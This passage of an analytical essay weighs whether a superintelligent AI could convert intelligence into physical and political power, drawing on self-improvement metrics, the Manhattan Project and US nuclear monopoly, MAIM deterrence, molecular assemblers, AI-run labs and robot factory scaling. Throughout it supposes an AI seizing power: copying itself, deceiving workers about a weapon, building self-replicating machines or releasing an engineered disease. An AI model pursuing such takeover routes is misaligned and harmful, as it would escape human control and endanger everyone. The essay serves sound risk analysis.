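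Six weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models' capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). By then the company had released three more versions of Gemini 4, so he may have been describing a leap that came after the October report. He was also talking about the cause of progress, while the index measured its pace. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort just to improve at the same rate, and AI could supply most of the extra effort without the index rising any faster. Still, an interview with the head of a company competing for customers is weaker evidence than a measurement, even an inconclusive one.

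### Kaplan on algorithms and chips

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in what models can do in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had generally guessed. This supports the first step of the explosion argument, that software can improve enormously without a matching increase in the computing power used for training.

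Yet Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are about different uses of chips. Researchers may find a recipe that needs only a modest training run after thousands of experiments that also needed chips. The size of the final run is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power the search for the recipe used, and Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure the search.

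Kaplan was replying to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies should agree limits on AI development based partly on pretraining loss. This is a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for solving problems, and it can make a model far more capable without changing this loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with their scores on the same index that METR used:

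| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI made almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3 as measured by pretraining loss, and GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models on that measure. On the index, however, o3 was clearly ahead. So two people can disagree about how fast AI is improving just because they use different measures.

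### Faster AI and knowledge of nature

AI research suits this kind of feedback loop unusually well. Its experiments are programs, often running on the same chips as the AI that designed them. Many take only hours or days, thousands can run at once, and the computer can usually score the results. The systems being studied are also man-made, and researchers can copy them, stop them and take them apart. Mathematics has most of these advantages too, which is why better models led to new theorems so quickly in 2026.

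Particle physicists have to wait for equipment. CERN's governing council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012. Suppose it takes 20 years to discover and confirm a new law: 12 to think, calculate and analyse data, and eight to build and run an experiment. If a machine did the first part 1,000 times as fast, that part would take four or five days, but the whole discovery would still take just over eight years. Amdahl's formula gives an overall speedup of about 2.5 times.

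If r were 2 and the first doubling took six months, the machine's software would become 1,000 times as capable in under 20 months. It could then spend more than six years waiting for the experiment to finish. Meanwhile, it could search old data, as astronomers might have done with Mercury's orbit, or invent an experiment that took two years instead of eight. How much construction time it could save depends on laboratories and factories, which need more than better software.

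The benchmarks behind the 2026 estimates can't show this difference, because they use tasks whose answers somebody can already check. A model could get the top score on every one without adding anything to what physicists know about gravity.

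## The atomic bomb: from a discovery in physics to political power

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, in uranium. About six and a half years later, on 16 July 1945, the United States tested an atomic bomb in New Mexico, and within a month it had destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs. Few if any other discoveries in physics have become a decisive weapon so quickly. The bomb is therefore the best historical support for the idea that a machine could turn a superior understanding of nature into power.

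### Fast theory and slow governments

Physicists worked out the theory very quickly. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts that Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained fission within weeks of hearing about it. A bomb also needs a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom makes others split. After the news of fission came out in January 1939, three physicists independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week. Leo Szilard, who had thought of it in 1933, tried to stop them from publishing, but a French team published anyway. On 29 April the New York Times ran an article about the possibility of huge explosions, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission the same day.

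Before Hahn's discovery, though, physicists had misread the evidence for four years. Enrico Fermi's team split uranium in 1934 but thought it had made new, heavier elements, and Fermi won a Nobel Prize for them. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the atoms might be breaking apart, but she offered no proof and hardly anyone noticed. A superintelligence reading Fermi's results might have seen that Noddack's idea was promising, but someone would still have had to confirm it with chemical experiments.

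The longest delay was mainly administrative. From late 1939, a badly run committee oversaw the American programme for three years, with a total budget of about $15 million. British scientists sent a report on their much more advanced work, but the committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to the American scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant eventually flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. The programme got full government backing in September 1942 and spent more than 100 times as much in the next three years as in the previous three. A superintelligence on the Allied side might have saved more time by persuading officials than by doing physics.

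### What the money bought

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the wartime programme's spending up to the end of 1945, in dollars of the time:

| Site or purpose | Cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium production) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium production) | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
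| Overheads and other plants | 64 | 3% |

The historian Alex Wellerstein points out that about 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants for producing the bombs' nuclear material. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) also quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, telling Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". A machine that did all the research and design for free would have cut the project's cost by only about 8%. It might have saved much more by choosing the best production method, because the Americans paid for several at once without knowing which would work.

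The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in 1944. Many soon left and were replaced, so around 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945 (Wellerstein, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, 2013). At Hanford, about a fifth of the construction workers had to be replaced every month. By 1945, Oak Ridge had about 75,000 residents and Los Alamos had 6,000 (National Park Service, *What is the Manhattan Project?*).

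The project was enormous, but the United States could easily afford it. Ord calculates that the whole programme cost as much as nine days of the American war effort. Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union also tried to develop a bomb during the war, but none of them came close to finishing on its own. Germany was not far behind in scientific understanding but never started the industrial stage. Japan had about 100 researchers working on the problem, and the Soviet Union had about 20 scientists in 1943.

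Ord warns that the scientists mattered more than these costs suggest, because they were cheap to employ but very hard to find. Hitler had driven many of the best physicists out of Europe, which helped the Americans and hurt the Germans. AI could remove that shortage, since a company can run thousands of copies of a good model. The factories would then make up an even larger share of the remaining work.

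According to Business Today, Alexandr Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, called the bomb "a homework problem compared to the Riemann Hypothesis". This is defensible as a claim about the theory, since three people found a key idea in about a week. But most of the money for the bomb went to the kinds of work that Wang lists as AI's remaining gaps, which are know-how, plumbing and experimentation. A rich, determined government filled those gaps for the bomb in three years, so even huge gaps can close quickly.

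A machine without a government's support would need some other way to get land, electricity and half a million workers, unless it could build and run its own factories. It might not need to tell the workers that they were building a weapon, and without knowing that, they could not refuse to help build one. Most people at Oak Ridge and Hanford did not know that they were helping to build a bomb until they heard about Hiroshima, and nearly all members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for.

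### Four years of monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* argues that the Americans could in theory have used that time to become an unchallengeable world government, and that people seriously discussed it then. The United States never tried, and its monopoly didn't even stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948, although it may have discouraged him from shooting down the planes that supplied the city.

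One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. About a month after Hiroshima, air force planners asked for at least 123, and preferably 466. In the spring of 1947, the stockpile probably held parts for seven, none fully assembled. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, puts the total at about 50 towards the end of 1948. Hardly anyone knew how small the stockpile was. Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the main law on atomic energy, complained in a 1949 speech that he couldn't tell whether the country had five bombs or 500 (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

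The air force would also have struggled to use them. It had about 60 suitable bombers in 1948. Before an attack, the crews would have needed five or six days to prepare, collect the bombs and fly to a base within range. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon considered a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but concluded that the Soviet Union would not surrender as a result.

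Even a surrender wouldn't have given the United States authority over the world. After Japan surrendered, the Americans sent several hundred thousand troops and governed largely through the existing Japanese state, with the emperor's cooperation. To do this everywhere, they would have needed a vast army, but voters wanted the soldiers home, and between 1945 and 1947 the armed forces shrank from about 12 million to 1.6 million. In 1946 the government also proposed putting all atomic weapons under an international authority, but the plan failed when the Soviet Union objected to its inspection terms.

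Bostrom puts more weight on the consequences of conquest. According to a reader's summary of *Superintelligence*, he thinks the United States had a decisive strategic advantage after the war, but that the moral, economic, political and human consequences of using it were too severe. The Harmon report suggests that he overrates the advantage. A government with a decisive advantage could expect to win, whereas American planners expected to kill millions of people and still have a war to fight. Moral restraint probably mattered, but the Americans never had to choose between restraint and an easy victory. Their conduct is therefore weak evidence of what a government, or a machine, would do if it had that choice.

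### Which limits would apply to a machine

A shortage of weapons would also limit a machine, as long as it depended on factories that people controlled. Delivery might be much less of a problem, because a cyberattack requires no bombers and an AI system can copy itself to another computer in far less than five days.

Political limits would depend on who was in charge. A president using a superintelligence would still have to deal with voters, allies and generals, but a machine acting for itself would have no voters. Bostrom notes that people plotting to seize power have to worry about informers and about a smaller group of plotters later overthrowing them. Copies of one AI model might trust one another more than human plotters do, if they really had the same goals.

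Some other reasons for restraint on Bostrom's list depend on the machine's goals. A machine with limited goals, or one content with a good enough result, might see no point in conquering anyone. If its goals always required more resources, it would have a reason to continue. Moral restraint is also possible, since developers try to train it into their models, but nobody can take it for granted.

The American monopoly also ended before the United States could do much with it. Soviet spies collected about 10,000 pages of documents, which by common estimates saved the Soviet bomb program one or two years. Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was possible, and the Americans revealed that at Hiroshima. Rivals of the first company or country to build a superintelligence would likewise learn that it was possible as soon as it became public.

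But an AI lead could grow in a way that the American lead did not, because bombs don't help to design better bombs. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from a think tank in Washington, argues that a small lead could expand rapidly once one side automates AI research. Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart. If capability always doubles every six months, the leader stays exactly twice as capable as the follower. But if r is 2, so that the doublings speed up from the same six-month start, the leader completes its tenth when the follower has managed only about 3.3. The ratio between them is then

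2^10 ÷ 2^3.3 ≈ 100

If r were 0.5, with the same six-month delay, the ratio would shrink instead. A monopoly of a few months could therefore matter far more or far less than America's four-year monopoly, depending on r, which nobody has measured well.

In "From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls the first atomic bomb "perhaps overrated" and says the step from there to the hydrogen bomb was arguably just as important. The first American hydrogen device, tested in 1952, released about 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. But it didn't let the United States rule the Soviet Union either, since the Soviets already had atomic bombs and tested a comparable hydrogen bomb three years later.

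### AI as a "wonder weapon"

People who compare superintelligence to the bomb usually have a sudden military breakthrough in mind. Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND described one to the US Senate in March 2025, drawing on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. In Mitre (2025), *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, he warns that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of mental tasks, might produce a "wonder weapon". His example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't launch one in return.

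Wonder weapons are only one of Mitre's five problems, and he says that AGI "might" produce them. He also points out that in military history, adopting a new technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. That fits the American monopoly, since the United States invented the bomb years before it had a large force that could use it. The American arsenal peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

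The political scientist James Fearon thinks such a breakthrough is unlikely to give anyone control over a country that has nuclear weapons. His chapter appears in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Until 1945, attackers had to defeat a country's army before they could destroy its cities, but a country with nuclear weapons can destroy an attacker's cities even while its own army is losing. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and it would remain so even if AI made the American economy ten times larger.

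To escape this threat, an attacker would have to destroy all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one of them from arriving. Fearon argues that either task needs thousands of things to go right the first time, with no realistic test beforehand. Suppose that 1,000 independent steps all have to succeed, and that each is 99.9% reliable. The chance of complete success is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

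For the attack to have a 99% chance of success, each step would have to be 99.999% reliable. Spare equipment could improve these odds, but the defender would also be adding decoys and moving its weapons. A superintelligence might not know whether the attack would work, even with an excellent plan.

Fearon admits that his argument fails if AI can control the minds of a country's leaders, which he considers fanciful. He is less sure about an AI that could disable an enemy's military communications while protecting its own side's. He thinks this could greatly help conventional forces, at least for a while. He worries more that AI will help terrorists and other small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. That would be a disaster, but it would leave the world with less government rather than a single ruler.

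His argument is convincing for a contest between states. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted to rule the world would have to deal with all of them. But he says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves, and deterrence may work differently against them. A president doesn't want to lose New York, but a machine might care only about the people and equipment there that it needs, and it would be much harder to deter once it no longer needed them.

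### Deterrence by sabotage

Leaders who believe a rival is about to build a wonder weapon may attack first, even if the weapon would never have worked. Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI as well as on what it can do.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang tried to turn this fear into a source of stability in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt used to run Google. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate the world with AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first with secret cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. They think sabotage is easy enough that this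 deterrence already exists.

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article in favour of MAIM, compares it to the stable balance that replaced the pursuit of nuclear monopoly. But that balance came after both sides had the weapon, while MAIM is supposed to stop either side from getting superintelligence. The closer comparison is with 1945 to 1949, when only the Americans had atomic bombs and they had strong reasons to stop the Soviet programme, but didn't attack it. They also misjudged how close the Soviets were to a bomb. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA still thought the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

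An AI project would probably be harder to judge. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only give a wide range for how much the company had sped up. A foreign spy agency would have much less evidence when deciding whether to bomb a data centre. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so a state that looked closely enough to tell them apart would also see its rival's military and commercial secrets.

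*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence as an alternative to a race, but lists several weaknesses. Sabotage could escalate into war, and it would probably slow AI development without stopping it permanently. If companies protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Better security, which companies also need to keep criminals from stealing their models, would therefore make MAIM more dangerous.

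Sabotage has delayed weapons programmes. The Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in Norway that supplied the German nuclear programme, and it remains unclear whether enough of its product ever reached Germany. The Allies could target the plant because it stood in one known place. States could threaten a large AI training run in much the same way while it needed a huge data centre. But once someone had copied the finished model elsewhere, destroying the data centre would not destroy the model.

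## Molecular assemblers and robot factories: gaining physical capability

A copied AI model still needs chips and electricity, and so far people make the chips and run the power stations. To manage without people, an AI would have to make things itself, starting with only computers and an internet connection. The captives in Yudkowsky's story do this by tricking someone into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines, and he considers something similar a realistic option for a superintelligence. A less exotic option is to direct robots in ordinary factories to build more robots.

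Either way, the superintelligence would gain physical power through machines that copy themselves. Suppose a molecular machine weighs as much as a bacterium, about 10^-15 kg, and can copy itself in an hour. If materials and energy never ran short, 80 doublings would produce about a million tonnes of machines in a little over three days. Robots would copy themselves far more slowly, but unlike these molecular machines, they are known to be possible.

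### Drexler and Smalley on molecular assemblers

The idea of tiny machines that build more of themselves comes mainly from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who described molecular assemblers in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. An assembler would hold reactive molecules in position so that they bond where the designer wants, and build large objects by repeating this an enormous number of times. Drexler expects such machines to be very productive because small parts have less distance to travel. If an arm is a millionth as long but moves at the same speed, it finishes each stroke in a millionth of the time. A factory of such arms could process its own weight in parts in one second, while a full-sized factory might take eleven and a half days.

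The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought assemblers were impossible. In a 2001 article cited in an open letter by Drexler, he said they would "never" arrive. He had two main objections. An assembler's "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so not enough of them would fit around the spot where a reaction happens. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

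*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the letters the two men then exchanged. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. He said an assembler would bring molecules together without gripping individual atoms, as enzymes in living cells do. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry but pointed out that they need water. He argued that living things can't make steel or a crystal of silicon, so an assembler that worked the same way couldn't build a laser or a radio. He asked Drexler to describe any equally precise chemistry that worked without water.

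Drexler answered that his factories would be dry, with conveyors and positioning arms doing the job that water and random collisions do in a cell. The arms would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules apart until they were needed. Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually not in the way you want. To steer the reaction, the arm would need a tip about as elaborate as an enzyme. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably without one.

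Drexler was right about the fingers, since Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler never proposed. But Smalley asked a good question about which reactions would work, and neither man could settle it by argument. Smalley was also wrong to treat the lack of a working method as a sign that there couldn't be one.

### What happened when researchers tried

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), titotal, the physicist who had replied to Yudkowsky about the apple, looked into what had become of the idea. The title comes from Yudkowsky's name for the machines. Diamondoids are small, stiff cages of carbon that resemble fragments of diamond, and they seemed the most promising building material.

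The main project was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They planned to start by placing atoms on a diamond surface and eventually build a factory that could copy itself. Under their schedule, such factories would be on sale by 2030.

One of their papers simulates a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms to the surface and deposits them. Friction hardly exists at that scale, so the tool has to bond to the atoms to hold them. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away. In the simulations, even the better of two tools failed to release the atoms four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation it succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe. Two tools that touched could also fuse together, which would be a problem in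 a factory that needs vast numbers of them.

Only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project, and it gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group in the world had ever imaged the atoms on a diamond surface, and without an image you can't tell whether the tool has worked. The team switched to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch with a tip. The collaboration never placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond. titotal guesses that, at the 2023 pace of research, factories like Drexler's are at least 60 years away, if anyone ever builds them.

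Ten months of work by one team is weak evidence that something is impossible, but better evidence of the kind of obstacle that stops such a project. The theorists had compared many designs for the tool, but the experimenters failed because the surface was hard to see. A superintelligence might have foreseen this and chosen another material, but it would still have needed a microscope and someone to prepare the samples.

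Several readers complained that titotal had mostly discussed human research. This is fair, since titotal explicitly set aside the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

### Living cells as proof that replication is possible

Molecular machines can copy themselves, because every living cell does it. titotal accepts this and points out that bacteria, unlike nanofactories, already exist. Some readers concluded that a hostile AI wouldn't need to build with diamond, since it could redesign living organisms instead.

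Cells show that soft molecular machines can replicate in water. It's less clear that any other design could do it much better. *Grey goo is unlikely* argues that the alternatives face physical limits. A microscopic machine can't keep one part much hotter than another, for example, so it couldn't melt material and shape it as a 3D printer does. It would also replicate slowly if it needed anything rare. Algae and bacteria often stop growing for lack of iron, and a mechanical replicator that used a lot of metal would have the same problem. But evolution is a poor guide to what a designer can achieve, as it never produced a jet engine or a computer chip.

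Living cells have another drawback for a machine trying to replace people. In *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, the blogger dankrad points out that the cells would have to communicate with one another, run software and follow the AI's instructions, and nobody knows how to make them do this. An engineered disease could kill a huge number of people without any of these abilities. But it wouldn't make chips or keep the power on, so a machine that released one before it could do that work without people might destroy itself as well as its makers.

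titotal's readers also argued about how much it matters if the diamond machines turn out not to work. One compared Yudkowsky to a passenger who says that the boilers will explode and sink the ship. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, the passenger says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. Others replied that the boilers were only ever an example of what a clever saboteur might do. Both sides have a point. Suppose a machine has five independent ways to gain physical power, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 67%, and ruling one out lowers it to 59%. The drop should be larger if people had chosen that one as their clearest example.

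### Getting the design right the first time

Yudkowsky's plan depends on speed and secrecy. The machine can't spend years running experiments in human-owned laboratories, so it has to get the design almost right by calculation, which dankrad doubts it could do. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already measured how every component behaves. Nobody has measured how the parts of a molecular factory behave.

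The natural reply is that physicists already know the laws that govern atoms, so the machine could simulate everything. However, it couldn't do this exactly. The quantum state of n electrons depends on 3n coordinates, so a computer that stored just ten points for each coordinate would need

10^(3n) numbers

A water molecule has ten electrons and would need 10^30 numbers. Benzene has 42 and would need 10^126, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

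Chemists therefore use approximations. With the most popular one, a molecule ten times as large takes roughly 1,000 times as long to compute, which is manageable. These methods are often accurate, but chemists learn where they fail by comparing them with experiments. The two simulations of the carbon tool gave success rates of about 20% and 100%, and someone would have to try the tool on real diamond to find out which was closer. A superintelligence would surely invent better approximations, and it could check the faster ones against slower, more accurate ones. This would be harder for materials and conditions that hardly anyone has measured.

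Yudkowsky replied under dankrad's post that people had said the same about proteins in 2008, when they told him that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold. He had claimed only that it could do so for proteins chosen because their folding was easy to predict. AlphaFold, though nowhere near superintelligent, later predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general.

This is a good reply, especially the part about choosing easy cases, because a designer only has to predict how the molecules in the design behave. But AlphaFold relied on biologists' huge collection of measured structures, and no such collection exists for diamond machinery. Its success is therefore better evidence that AI can make excellent use of past experiments than that it can do without experiments.

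One of dankrad's readers quotes a passage in which Drexler takes a middle position. He says that engineers built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses, so a good design can work despite gaps in the designer's knowledge. But he also says that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel from the laws of physics. Engineers look it up, or pull a sample in a machine until it breaks.

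dankrad's conclusion is modest. People who wanted to could probably delay such machines by years, because the machine would need first-rate laboratories and their staff. Even if a superintelligence needed only a tenth as many experiments as a human team, it would have to get those experiments done somewhere.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

This dispute is about what Amodei calls the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. In his 2024 essay, he writes that slow experiments, missing data and chaotic systems can hold back even a very intelligent machine. He also lists limits that people impose through laws, habits and institutions, such as the rules for clinical trials, and absolute limits set by physics, such as the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

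Amodei describes an AI that respects human limits because it has good values. An AI trying to seize power wouldn't respect them, so laws would hold it back only as far as people could enforce them. The other four limits would still apply.

A superintelligence could shorten a research project by thinking faster, and shorten it further by choosing better experiments. Suppose a project needs 50 rounds of experiments, one after another, and each round takes two weeks of thinking and one week in the laboratory. The project takes 150 weeks. A machine that thinks instantly would finish in 50 weeks, and, as in Amdahl's formula, faster thinking couldn't reduce that further because the laboratory work would remain. If the machine also chose its experiments so well that it needed only ten rounds, it would finish in ten weeks.

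Amodei expects large gains of this kind in biology. He thinks a small number of discoveries, mostly new tools and techniques, drive more than half of progress there, and that more talented researchers could make them at ten times the present rate or faster. One of his examples is CRISPR, a natural defence system in bacteria that biologists now use to edit genes. They had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could be used this way. The experiments could have started much earlier if someone had thought of them.

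### Laboratories run by AI

AI can also save time by running the laboratory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes self-driving laboratories, in which a program chooses an experiment, turns it into instructions for automated equipment, analyses the results and uses them to choose the next experiment.

The largest published example comes from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. They wanted to make a protein more cheaply, using cell machinery rather than living cells. According to R&D World, GPT-5 designed and analysed 36,000 experiments over six months, with minimal human intervention, and cut the cost to $422 per gram. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that this was 40% below the best previous cost, and that each litre yielded 27% more protein.

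OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories exist to remove it. Some of the bottleneck appears to remain. Blotnick, in *Ginkgo Bioworks' Autonomous Laboratory Driven by OpenAI's GPT-5 Achieves 40% Improvement*, notes that the project's 36,000 experiments came in six rounds. Each round had about 6,000 experiments, but there was only about one round a month. Automation let GPT-5 test thousands of things at once, but it had only five chances to use the results of one round to plan the next.

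The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. The protein was a standard one researchers use to compare methods, and the goal was a number the equipment could measure. GPT-5 is also an old model now, and a newer one might have needed fewer experiments.

Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, used far fewer experiments. AI agents controlled equipment that grows thin films of a battery material, and had to revise a written explanation of the process after each result. In 18 experiments, the agents grew high-quality crystals and found that these formed well only between 650 and 690 °C. They also found that crystals began to form abruptly above a certain temperature. This work looks more like science than the search for a cheaper recipe does, because another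 researcher can read the explanation and test it. But the study was a single run on one material, using equipment that people had already built for the purpose.

That last condition applies widely. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, stresses that such laboratories depend on far more than the language model. Some run smoothly but can perform only a few kinds of movement, while others have dexterous robots that are hard to connect to an AI. A machine trying to develop molecular factories would need equipment for that job, which hardly anyone has.

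Scientists may also end up with far more ideas than they can test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validation the new bottleneck in science. The company thinks the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to check all the ideas that AI agents will produce. A laboratory can test more ideas than before and still fall behind if AI produces them faster than its equipment can test them.

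### Robots that build robots

Robots need no new chemistry, and factories already make them by the million, though most of those are vacuum cleaners. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how many the world made in 2025 and how fast production was growing:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
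| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid robots have the fastest growth, but Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend. The numbers are tiny, and because humanoids can't yet do much useful work, most buyers want them for research or publicity.

Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual jobs. Money would hardly be a problem, but building a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Parts could also run short. They estimate that each humanoid needs six gearboxes of a type that the world makes about 3 million of a year, which is enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if all of them were used that way. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they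 think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

This estimate leaves out the possibility that matters most here, robots building robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how this could happen in three stages. At first AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with present technology the whole system of robots and factories could double about once a year. Davidson and Hadshar think molecular machines could eventually shorten the doubling time to days or weeks.

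Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also arrives at about a year, using US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Suppose, to simplify, that an economy makes only machinery. It has 100 tonnes of machines, which make another 100 tonnes a year, and 30 tonnes go on materials and wear. The remaining 70 tonnes can become new capacity, so the economy grows at

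(100 − 30) ÷ 100 = 70% a year

If the new machines start work as soon as they are finished, the stock doubles in about one year. Binder does the corresponding calculation for the real economy, with robots and chips replacing workers. Allowing for construction time, the stock still doubles in well under two years.

Today's economy grows much more slowly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that wear out. Cheap robots would change this quickly. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. He adds that even if one task in 20 could not be automated, workers could move to it from all the others, and production could grow 20-fold before there were too few workers.

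Binder's figure is for an economy that is already fully automated. Getting there takes longer, and he expects total production to take several years to double once AI can do all human mental work. His tables also use averages for whole industries, which can hide reliance on a single part that only a few factories make, such as a precision gearbox. I trust the calculation more as a guide to how fast robots could multiply in the long run than as a forecast for the first five years.

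The doubling time makes an enormous difference. Going from 1 million robots to 10 billion, more than one for every person alive, means multiplying the number by 10,000. That takes

log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 doublings

or about 13 years at one doubling a year and 13 months at one a month. Production usually gets cheaper and faster with experience, so the pace might start near one figure and move towards the other. If the first doubling took a year and each one after that took 20% less time than the last, 13 doublings would take just under five years.

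Doubling every month would be very hard with factories like today's. If a factory takes six months to build, the number of factories would grow 64-fold in that time, so 63 would have to be under construction for every one in operation. With yearly doubling, the ratio would be only about 0.4. Monthly doubling would probably need completely different factories, so the timing would again depend on how long new technology takes to develop.

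To stop depending on people, a machine would need enough robots to run the mines, power stations and chip factories that kept it going. That is fewer than 10 billion, but nobody knows how many fewer. Until then, it would need a lot of human help. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take factory space equal to about 20 of Tesla's huge Texas plant. Building those factories would take around 40,000 workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000, a workforce roughly the size of the Manhattan Project's at its peak. Nobody could hide a project that large, but the machine might not need to hide it. Binder expects companies and governments to build the robots for profit and to keep up with their rivals, and thinks that if one US state banned them, the factories would move to a neighbouring state.

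People would then supply the physical power themselves, and at first they would own it. Binder worries about what the owners would do with it. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and fight, and he thinks this is a large part of why governments listen to them. A president, company or machine that ruled with automated factories and weapons wouldn't need citizens for either. But as long as the robots couldn't make their own gearboxes and chips, the people who made those parts could still refuse to supply them.

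## The Spanish conquests and the argument that the more capable side wins

A machine with no robots of its own could still gain physical power if enough people fought for it. In the sixteenth century, small groups of Europeans came to rule huge populations partly by recruiting local people to fight on their side. In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used three of these campaigns to argue that a modest lead might be enough for an AI to take over the world. He was disputing the idea that an AI would have to be stronger than everyone else combined, probably through some astonishing new technology.

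### Three small forces

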